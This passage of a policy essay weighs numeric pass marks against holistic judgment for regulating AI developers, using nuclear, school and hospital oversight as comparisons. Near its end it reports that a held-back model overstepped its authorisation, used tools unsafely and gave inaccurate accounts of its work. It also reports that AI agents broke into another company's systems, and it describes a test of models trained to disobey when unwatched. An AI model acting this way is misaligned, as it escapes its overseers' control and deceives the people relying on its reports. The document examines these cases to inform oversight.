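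Management accepted the training but not the regular assessments. Felts (2023), in *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations*, agreed with outside commenters that routinely inspecting culture appeared to contradict an earlier decision by the commissioners. He also declined the change for column 2, reasoning that the 2015 decision had deliberately moved the threshold for all significant oversight, including culture evaluations, and that inspectors already had to check that operators had properly considered culture.

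That explains how the rules fit together, but it doesn't address the team's objection that in 2015 nobody had examined the effect on oversight of culture. Felts did offer two alternatives: inspectors who came across a cultural problem could ask for a follow-up inspection of any part of the plant's culture, and managers would raise signs of trouble with operators after quarterly reviews. Both rely on someone noticing a problem and deciding to act, and neither adds a threshold that requires action.

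### White findings stop adding up

In 2025, Gavrilas recommended that accumulated white results should no longer move a plant into column 3. She argued that each one represents a limited risk and deserves its own response, and that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated whites since 2015. She acknowledged that plants might stay in column 2 longer than they should, and that the NRC would lose its independent check on whether culture had contributed. She suggested a separate follow-up inspection as a remedy.

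Commissioner Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the absence of such plants might mean the rule was working, because operators had avoided a third white finding. Another possible explanation is that the NRC had raised the threshold in 2015, so fewer plants reached it.

*Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) supported the change because the oversight process was never meant to predict decline. Nieh trusted the inspectors who work permanently at each plant to notice problems. He also cautioned against directing staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture, since the NRC has few experts in behavioural science and saw no sign of a problem to justify the effort. His position is hard to reconcile with McKenna's account, in which the NRC designed the culture programme to catch weaknesses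 before they affected performance.

The commissioners approved the change in January 2026 (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Two of the five approved the whole package, and the other three approved only parts of it (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2026).

They also decided that white findings an operator discovers itself would no longer count towards its column. This removes a reason not to look for problems. But it could also hide a decline, as Gavrilas conceded, and may lead to arguments about who found a problem first.

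### What Davis-Besse shows about thresholds

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The Reactor Oversight Process had been in use for almost two years and had given no warning. The plant was in column 1 and received only routine inspections. Its unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen but remained below the limit of one gallon per minute. Rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters inside the building, but none of the indicators covered this.

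Investigators concluded that a weak safety culture was the root cause. An NRC task force also found that the agency's own inspections had missed problems with how the plant handled employees' concerns.

In 2004, the commissioners rejected both a regulation on safety culture and routine inspections of it. They told staff to make better use of the cross-cutting areas, rely on inspectors' observations instead of surveying employees, and decide for each plant in column 3 whether it needed a culture evaluation. These changes took effect in 2006.

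The new evaluations began at column 3, so they would have missed Davis-Besse itself, which was in column 1. The cross-cutting counts could have identified it, but only if inspectors had recorded enough findings there, and they couldn't record problems they hadn't noticed. The routine assessments that the team proposed in 2022 would have covered a plant like Davis-Besse regardless of its colour ratings.

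The case shows that a plant can meet every threshold while its culture deteriorates, if the thresholds measure equipment and events. The same could happen at Larkfield, the invented AI developer. A regulator that counted incidents there might find nothing wrong until the company released a model it should have held back.

The Davis-Besse case doesn't show that graded judgment would have done better. The corrosion had probably started by the late 1990s, when the NRC was still grading plants, and those grades hadn't revealed it either. In late 2001, NRC staff already suspected that reactors like Davis-Besse's had cracks around the openings in the lid. They considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February, though no threshold required them to.

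## Can a numeric threshold for AI developers be justified?

In late 2001, NRC staff and the owner of Davis-Besse could bargain over a shutdown date because no rule set the probability of cracks in the reactor lid at which the plant had to close. With such a rule, they could still have argued about the probability, but not about whether a given probability required a shutdown. AI companies face similar pressure when a release date is near. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder.

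A number also makes the regulator's decisions easier to predict. A developer that knows the limit before it trains a model can budget for the tests and safeguards it will need. It can also check whether the regulator holds its competitors to the same limit. Unequal treatment was one of the main complaints about the grades the NRC gave nuclear plants before 2000.

Outsiders can also see when a developer weakens a numeric threshold. Stelling and colleagues found an example in Google DeepMind's safety framework, which has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 described this as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 omits the figure and the fixed baseline, and refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". If both versions had contained only the word "substantial", the company could have changed its interpretation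 without changing the text.

How much these advantages matter depends on what the number measures. The number could be the probability of a disaster, a company's score on a list of criteria, or a model's test result.

### A limit on risk

Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that they are below risk limits set by regulators. Their example limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and AI systems that escape human control. It is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power.

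The figures are only illustrations, and a regulator would have to make them more specific before setting a real limit. They have no time period, and 1 in 100,000 per year allows about ten times as much risk as 1 in 100,000 per decade. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each developer or to the whole industry. If nine companies each ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 11,000 a year.

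The total risk a threshold allows also depends on how risks are divided into categories. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This left the total about the same. If an AI regulator instead split "biological weapons" into five narrower categories and kept the limit of 1 in 100,000 for each, it would allow five times the risk.

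A limit should also be stricter when the harm is larger. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators in various industries accept yearly probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Wasil and colleagues' limit for loss of control is 1 in 100,000, and that category includes human extinction, which would kill about eight million times as many people. If their limit is yearly, it is ten times as high as the highest probability in the survey.

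Koessler and colleagues think companies should start to define risk limits now but shouldn't yet let them decide anything alone. They recommend the following steps:

1. Set a limit on the probability and severity of a harm.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
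4. Use that level as the capability threshold, and test models against it.

The company would then base its decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because it can measure what a model can do more reliably than it can estimate how many deaths it might cause. Companies currently set their thresholds for hacking and biological weapons separately, so one may allow far more risk than the other. Expressing both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal any difference.

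In this scheme the risk limit should "inform" decisions, not "determine" them. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates or if the model's abilities had large benefits. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it restores much of the freedom that the limit was meant to remove. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could have to notify its board or a regulator when the estimate exceeds the limit, and that the board or regulator might have the power to veto the release.

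### What would show that a risk is low enough?

A clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of rare events. If a disaster has probability *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, a developer exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of getting through about 300,000 years without a disaster. A developer would therefore need a clean record of that length to show, with 95% confidence, that its risk was below the limit.

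Serious reactor accidents are too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their risk by counting them, so they calculate it from smaller, more frequent failures, such as pumps that don't start. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past AI incidents, so estimates rest mostly on models and expert judgment. Assessors can still break a disaster into steps. For a biological attack, these might be having the idea, acquiring the material, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

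Suppose experts give each of these five steps a 1 in 10 chance of success, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, which is the limit. If the true chance at each step is 1 in 5, each estimate is off by only a factor of two, but the overall risk is 1 in 3,125, or 32 times the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend giving the steps to separate assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total towards a convenient answer but doesn't prevent honest errors from multiplying.

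Wasil and colleagues describe other evidence a developer could offer. In one test, the developer receives 100 models that behave identically, but researchers have trained some of them to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching. The developer has to identify those models by examining the internal workings of all 100. Classifying all 100 correctly would be impressive, but by the same arithmetic as before, it would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and nobody knows how to convert that rate into a probability of catastrophe.

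Developers have made little progress in producing such estimates. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 states how likely a severe harm must be for the company to stop. Some do quantify severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms only in words, from low to very high. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that thresholds in the frameworks were still rarely quantitative.

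A regulator could therefore set a risk limit today but couldn't confirm that a developer was below it, though it might be able to show that a developer was above it. If several independent teams put the risk from a model at 1 in 100 and all overestimated it by a factor of 100, the true risk of 1 in 10,000 would still be ten times the limit. This makes a risk limit more useful for stopping the worst cases than for certifying that the others are safe.

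### A pass mark on a scorecard

A company's score on a list of criteria is much easier to obtain than a probability of disaster, but it is harder to say what score is enough. SaferAI's results for the twelve frameworks show how much depends on the choice of passing score.

| Pass mark | Companies that would pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 12 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 18% (the median) | 7 |
| 16% | 9 |

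No company would reach a pass mark of 50%, and even a hypothetical framework that combines the best of all twelve would pass by only four points. If the pass mark were the median, about half the companies would pass however good or bad their scores were. Seven of the twelve would pass because two are tied at 18%, and the same seven would pass if every company's score doubled or halved.

People who set professional exams can avoid both problems by using the Angoff method. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Each judge adds up their estimates, and the average of these totals becomes the pass mark. In many versions, the judges also discuss their differences, look at how real candidates did and then revise their estimates. The pass mark depends on what the judges think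 a competent person must know, so in principle everyone could pass or everyone could fail.

Judges could do the same for AI developers by estimating the score a minimally acceptable developer would get on each criterion. Here are estimates from three invented judges for the scheme that assessed Larkfield, next to Larkfield's own scores.

| Criterion | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
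| Its own testing | 80 | 85 | 75 | 95 |
| Outside testing | 70 | 75 | 65 | 90 |
| Security | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Incident reporting | 60 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Independent power to halt a release | 60 | 75 | 80 | 10 |
| **Average** | **70** | **78** | **71** | **70** |

The pass mark is 73, the average of 70, 78 and 71. Larkfield passed when the pass mark was 65 but now narrowly fails. It would have just passed with judge A alone, even though judge A thinks an acceptable developer needs to score at least 60 on the power to halt a release and Larkfield scored 10. The estimates for each criterion are therefore more useful than the total, because the scheme could turn them into minimum requirements.

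Defining "minimally acceptable" is harder. Medical examiners have met many doctors who were barely good enough, so they can picture one. The Future of Life Institute considers even the best-performing AI developers far from adequate, so its reviewers would have to imagine a company better than any that exists. A reviewer who believes that nobody can yet build very advanced AI safely might refuse to name any score.

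The panel would also have to agree on what the developer is acceptable for. A company whose models can only write marketing copy needs much less security than one whose models can break into hospital networks, so one pass mark wouldn't suit both. If the panel defined a minimally acceptable developer as one whose practices just keep the risk below a set limit, it would still need to set that limit, and it would need evidence of how much each practice reduces the risk.

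Even if the panel managed all this for SaferAI's 65 criteria, its pass mark would apply only to documents. A regulator could reasonably use it to reject a framework with obvious gaps, but would need other evidence to conclude that a company with a passing framework is safe to license.

### A measured limit on a model

Models' test results are easier to quantify than the quality of a company's management. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and weapons that kill indiscriminately. A set of AI models judges whether each of the chatbot's answers violates the benchmark's rules. The chatbot's score is the percentage of answers that do, and MLCommons converts it into one of five grades.

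Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The others depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference score. Among systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, meaning that people can download and run them, the two best scores are selected, and the worse of these is the reference. The last two columns show what the grades would require with two invented reference scores.

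| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference is 2% | If the reference is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 1% | At most 0.5% |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference | Below 3% | Below 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 3% to just under 6% | 1.5% to just under 3% |
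| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A chatbot that gives violating answers 2.5% of the time is graded Good if the reference rate is 2%. If the reference improves to 1%, the chatbot's grade drops to Fair, even if its answers stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because they expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. But a Good grade means that a chatbot is about as safe as the best small open models of the day, so a dangerous chatbot would be graded Good if those models were all just as dangerous.

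The 0.1% limit for Excellent is absolute. Ghosh and colleagues call it the current ideal and set it beyond what existing systems achieved, to encourage progress, rather than deriving it from an amount of harm that people could accept. An absolute safety standard would probably need a different limit for each hazard. The overall grade counts a defamatory answer the same as one that helps someone build a weapon, so a user has to check the grade for each category to tell them apart.

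Measurement error also affects the absolute limit more than the relative ones. MLCommons tuned its classifier to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. It makes the same kind of mistake on the reference systems' answers, so comparing a chatbot with them cancels out much of the error, though the uncertainty around a result can still span more than one grade. The 0.1% limit involves no comparison, so a perfectly safe chatbot would miss the top grade if the classifier wrongly flagged more than 1 in 1,000 of its answers.

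A relative limit can be easier to measure fairly, even though it is harder to defend as a definition of "safe". A buyer who wants the safer of two chatbots can use the relative grades with some confidence, but a regulator that required "Good" would in effect let whoever makes the best small open models set its standard.

### Objections to numbers, and how far they apply to words

Critics of numeric thresholds often complain of false precision, because a figure like 1 in 100,000 looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. An assessor can publish a range instead, but then has to decide which end to compare with the limit. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the developer meets the limit at the low end and exceeds it by a factor of 100 at the high end. A regulator that requires the whole range to be below the limit puts the burden of proof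 on the developer and will sometimes block a safe model. Assessors who write "low risk" also have to choose how to treat this uncertainty, but readers can't see how they did it.

Companies may also aim for the number instead of safety. This risk is greater with a numeric threshold than with holistic judgment, because a company can find out exactly what it needs to do to pass. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company outside the five leaders in AI capabilities scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

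MLCommons keeps some of its prompts and the details of its classifier secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, but secrecy doesn't make the test realistic. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model could therefore do well on a fixed set of prompts and still fail against an attacker who adapts them. Regulators can reduce the problem by changing the tests or making their own estimates, but both require highly skilled staff.

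With any fixed threshold, a small difference can have large consequences. Lowering SaferAI's hypothetical pass mark from 19% to 16% would let nine companies pass instead of five. A verdict in words has the same problem if it ends in yes or no, because companies of nearly equal quality can still get opposite results. Regulators can soften the effect by using two thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

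Critics say that middle standard is vague and can lead to excessive caution. It still seems a better model for AI than a single threshold, because it leaves uncertain cases to judgment but doesn't let anyone use judgment to excuse extreme ones.

Numeric thresholds can also become outdated quickly, and the easiest ones to measure usually do so fastest. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can count these operations, but the threshold will cover different models as training methods improve. Koessler and colleagues accept such limits only as a first filter for models that need closer attention. A limit on deaths doesn't depend on the technology, so it could last for decades, but it is the hardest to check. According to METR, the EU's code of practice addresses the problem of outdated thresholds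 by requiring that the tiers companies define for each serious risk include at least one that the model hasn't reached yet.

### How developers have treated their own thresholds

Most developers define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of risk is still "nascent and evolving". OpenAI makes an exception for AI that improves itself, where one threshold is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is more specific than "substantial acceleration", though someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent progress.

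Specific thresholds can embarrass a company whose model exceeds them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds. The final framework, published that August, left them out. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders could raise the question only because the draft was so specific.

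According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards needed at each level to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, instead has main sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with provisions for outside review. One appendix covers the old safety levels, and another covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure.

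Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A news report, *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, gives a more specific reason: the company had become increasingly unsure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

That uncertainty is a good reason not to claim that a model is clearly on the safe side of a threshold. It is a weaker reason to give up a commitment to pause, because a company that can't measure well could set the threshold earlier instead. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

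Competition is a separate consideration. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic insider expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the old thresholds were binding, but it also means the thresholds never offered much resistance to competitive pressure.

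Other companies have similar exceptions, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allows it to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. If every company may relax its safeguards because another has, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Numeric thresholds wouldn't prevent this, but a regulator could by applying the same limit to every company and refusing exceptions.

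The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It also recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that OpenAI notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

Developers currently rely largely on judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report, an internal advisory group assesses the model's level, and the company's leaders make the final decision. With Astra, the company acted before it had a definite answer. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty, and it works whether thresholds are set in words or numbers.

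Better measurements would help more than better wording. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The most direct test would be an experiment in which some novices use the model and others don't. A regulator could put a number on "meaningful", for instance by requiring stronger safeguards if the novices with the model complete twice as many steps as those without it. But the institute found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model it assessed, so nobody could have said whether those models met that numeric threshold.

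## When is a scheme without a pass mark defensible?

An assessor who lacks the measurements for a numeric threshold can still study a company closely and form an opinion. The strongest argument for relying on holistic judgment and setting no pass mark has four premises:

1. Safety culture has no agreed unit, so any line drawn across it would be arbitrary.
2. AI is too young a field to have a settled standard of good practice.
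3. A pass mark invites companies to stop improving once they reach it.
4. People speak more openly to reviewers who want to help them improve than to reviewers who could cost them a licence.

Even if all four are true, they are only reasons against a pass mark. Supporting holistic judgment also requires assuming that different assessors would reach similar judgments and that companies would correct the weaknesses they are told about. Otherwise a company's result depends on who assessed it, or the assessment leads to no improvements.

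### A missing unit and a young field

NEI, the American nuclear trade association, compared safety culture to personality in its 2009 draft, because people can observe either one only through behaviour and professed values. The comparison gives only limited support to the case against numbers, since psychologists routinely score personality. But they have no score at which a personality becomes acceptable, and AI assessors have the same problem with safety culture. Numbers can still be informative. The NRC's counts of findings helped to show which plants were likely to get worse, even though findings don't directly measure culture.

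The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop opening cross-cutting issues based on counts of findings. It thought the agency was drawing general conclusions from too little data, and that the industry's own process, run by plant managers, was "broader and more holistic". NEI may have been right about the data, but a regulated industry has an obvious reason to prefer its own judgment to its regulator's count, and AI developers have the same reason.

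The field is young. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent, and noted that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use nonpublic information. But people can recognise some bad practices long before they agree on good ones. We can already see that Larkfield, the invented developer, needs someone independent who can stop a release. A regulator could require that today and leave the rest of the assessment to judgment.

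The youth of the field can also justify having no pass mark, but only temporarily, so an AI scheme that relies on this reason should set a date for reconsidering. The nuclear industry has had a definition of safety culture since 1991, and the NRC still has no pass mark for it. Alaga and colleagues want people to start grading safety frameworks now partly because regulators may later have to decide whether a framework is adequate, and the necessary skills take time to develop. On this view, grading without a pass mark prepares people for a stricter regime.

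### What a pass mark does to effort

Schools provide good evidence that a threshold changes where people put their effort. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago's public schools before and after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set score. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils didn't improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. We would expect this pattern if teachers concentrated on the pupils they could get to the set score.

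An AI company might do the same and work on whichever criteria it could most easily raise to the required level. But companies can stop at the pass mark only once they have reached it. If a regulator agreed with the Future of Life Institute that no company is adequate yet and set its pass mark above every company's current level, they would all still have work to do. If the mark were low enough for today's companies to pass, they might stop improving, but the regulator could add grades above it, as one abandoned draft of California's SB 813 would have done with its "advanced" standard.

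### Do people speak more openly when less is at stake?

NEI's draft asserts that when a management team reviews its own culture, the most valuable insight often comes from frank discussion. That is plausible, but aviation provides better evidence. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

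Danish controllers probably didn't make 65 times as many mistakes that year, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting what they would previously have kept quiet. But the law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so confidentiality can't explain the whole increase. Controllers had not been scored before the law, so it changed the consequences for people who reported rather than removing a score.

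Assessors also seem to become more generous when their verdict has consequences. In *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (1997), I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams combined 22 studies of how managers rate employees. Ratings used for decisions such as pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. That is enough to move an employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. A panel may be lenient in the same way if it knows that its grade could lead to a company losing its licence.

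Both findings concern how a verdict is used, not whether it has a threshold. Staff could speak freely in a confidential review that ends in a score, but they would have good reason to be careful in an unscored review that could lead to the company's closure. The need for candour is therefore a reason to keep improvement reviews separate from licensing, but it is not on its own a reason to avoid numbers.

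### How often do inspectors agree?

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, tested its inspectors' consistency in *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017). Two inspectors independently carried out a short inspection at each of 24 primary schools that Ofsted had previously rated good. Each inspector decided whether the school was still good or needed a full inspection. They agreed at 22 of the 24 schools.

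This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. The inspectors would also agree sometimes by chance, because most good schools stay good. For example, if each inspector picked "still good" 80% of the time without looking at the school, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The inspectors also knew they were in a study, and they had only two options. Agreeing on one of five grades for an AI developer would be harder.

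Evidence from hospital inspections is less encouraging. *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (2017), by Alan Boyd and colleagues, examined a new system in which teams rated English hospitals on a four-point scale in areas such as safety and leadership. Individual inspectors read ten short descriptions taken from real inspection reports, then said which area each belonged to and what rating it deserved. Agreement varied greatly between descriptions. Some inspectors were unsure what the categories meant, and inspectors disagreed about how much allowance to make for a hospital's circumstances. Simulated group ratings were more consistent than individual ones.

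Averaging several assessors' scores can make the result more reliable. Suppose that half of the variation in one assessor's scores reflects real differences between companies and the other half is error, which gives a reliability of 0.5. If the assessors' errors are independent, the average of *k* assessors' scores has a reliability of 0.5*k* / (1 + 0.5(*k* − 1)). This is 0.75 for three assessors and about 0.88 for seven, the size of the AI Safety Index's panel. But the errors aren't independent if all seven reviewers read the same file from the same staff. They will all miss whatever the file leaves out, and averaging their grades won't reveal it.

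Detailed rules don't remove the problem. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), the legal scholar Daniel Ho reports on an experiment with food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, who work through a health code and record specific violations. Half of them, chosen at random, spent over four months visiting restaurants in pairs, recording violations separately and then discussing their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time.

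Agreeing on one yes-or-no question is much easier than agreeing on a list of violations, so the gap between 92% and 60% doesn't show that holistic judgment is more reliable than a checklist. But the experiment does weaken the assumption that an assessor can get rid of disagreement by splitting a judgment into items and counting them. Discussion helped more, as inspectors who had worked in pairs later found and scored 17% to 19% more violations than the control group when they inspected alone, and they appeared to become more consistent.

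Alaga and colleagues suggest grading AI safety frameworks with a Delphi study, in which graders first grade independently, then explain their reasons in a workshop and update their grades. This should be more informative than an average of private grades, provided the graders record their first grades before the most confident among them can influence the rest.

### Do organisations fix the weaknesses on the list?

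When IAEA teams return to a nuclear plant, they usually find that it has resolved most issues or is making satisfactory progress on them. This supports the idea that organisations act on a list of weaknesses even without a score. But combining resolved issues with those still in progress can hide how much work remains. If a plant has resolved 10 of 20 issues, is making satisfactory progress on nine and has neglected one, 95% are resolved or on track, yet half the weaknesses remain. Countries also invite these missions, so the plants that receive them may be more willing to change than a reluctant AI developer would be.

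A randomised trial in South Africa avoids the last problem. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (2003), by J. Warren Salmon and colleagues, followed 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal. Ten of them entered an accreditation programme, in which assessors compared them with a long list of standards and helped them improve. Average compliance with the standards rose from 38% to 76% in those ten hospitals and from 37% to 38% in the ten outside the programme.

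The hospitals clearly corrected many of the listed weaknesses. But the researchers measured eight indicators of the quality of care, and found little or no effect on any except the nurses' opinion of it. Better procedures may take time to help patients, or the standards may have covered the wrong things. Either could happen with AI developers, and nobody knows how much each of their practices reduces the risk.

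The programme also had a pass mark, since hospitals were working towards accreditation, so the trial can't show that a list of weaknesses is enough on its own. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that pass marks discourage improvement, at least for organisations that start well below them.

### England drops its one-word school grades

England recently changed how its schools regulator, Ofsted, reports its verdicts because of the old form's effect on people. Ofsted used to give each school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In November 2022, its inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading. They judged it good in four areas, including the quality of education, but inadequate in leadership and management because of failings in safeguarding, its work to protect children from harm. That made the overall grade inadequate, down from outstanding.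 The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. A coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

In the terms used for AI developers, safeguarding was a minimum requirement, and it worked as intended, since four good ratings couldn't make up for failing it. Such a rule makes sense for a school. But parents couldn't tell from a one-word rating whether a school had a serious, correctable failing or was bad at everything. When inspectors returned in the summer of 2023, they rated Caversham good.

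The government abolished the overall grade for state schools in September 2024, arguing that it gave parents little information and put too much at stake for schools. Ofsted continued to grade the separate areas on the same four-point scale for the rest of that school year. In cases like Caversham's, where safeguarding was the only serious problem, inspectors could now suspend the inspection and come back within three months, to give the school time to fix it. This is close to a pass with improvements, except that the school has to make the improvements before it passes.

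In November 2025, Ofsted introduced report cards. Inspectors now grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, and leadership and governance on a five-point scale: exceptional, strong standard, expected standard, needs attention and urgent improvement. They explain each grade in a short text. They judge safeguarding only as "met" or "not met".

England stopped combining a school's grades into one overall verdict, but it kept its other thresholds. The middle grade on a report card is called the expected standard, so readers can see which areas fall short. Schools must still meet a minimum requirement for safeguarding. By law, a school still needs "special measures" if it fails to give pupils an acceptable standard of education and its leaders haven't shown that they can improve it. That threshold is stated in words rather than numbers, and falling below it can lead to a change in who runs the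 school.

An independent review of the report cards' effect on staff wellbeing, which Ofsted commissioned, concluded in 2025 that they did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result, even though they had no overall grade. This fits the evidence on candour, because the consequences of a bad inspection had changed less than the wording of the results.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

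A judgment without a published threshold can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for how it reported its work to users.

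Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a more persistent model against one that would stop when it should.

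The criteria were public beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the previous model on 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same day, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

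But those figures compare two models and don't show how often a model may overstep its authority and still be released. Jain called the bar for releases "extremely high", but neither Reuters nor Mint reports a figure for it. Outsiders apparently knew what OpenAI tested for but not what result it required. OpenAI may well have precise limits internally, since it said in September that it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

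On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. That sounds like one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1.

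OpenAI may have acted consistently. GPT-6.1 could have been much worse in this respect, or its failures to stay within its authority could have been the deciding factor. But OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard had changed. A published limit would have let them check. They also hear about the model that failed, but not how narrowly the others passed.

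The decision still stopped OpenAI from releasing a planned product, which is more than most published grades have achieved. It did so because the people who made the judgment worked for the company that controlled the release. NRC staff had the authority to seek a shutdown at Davis-Besse, but they agreed to wait. An outside assessor of AI developers has less power than either group, so its judgment won't stop anything unless someone has agreed in advance to act on it.

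### Six conditions

A scheme without a pass mark is defensible if it meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | What the scheme has to do | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
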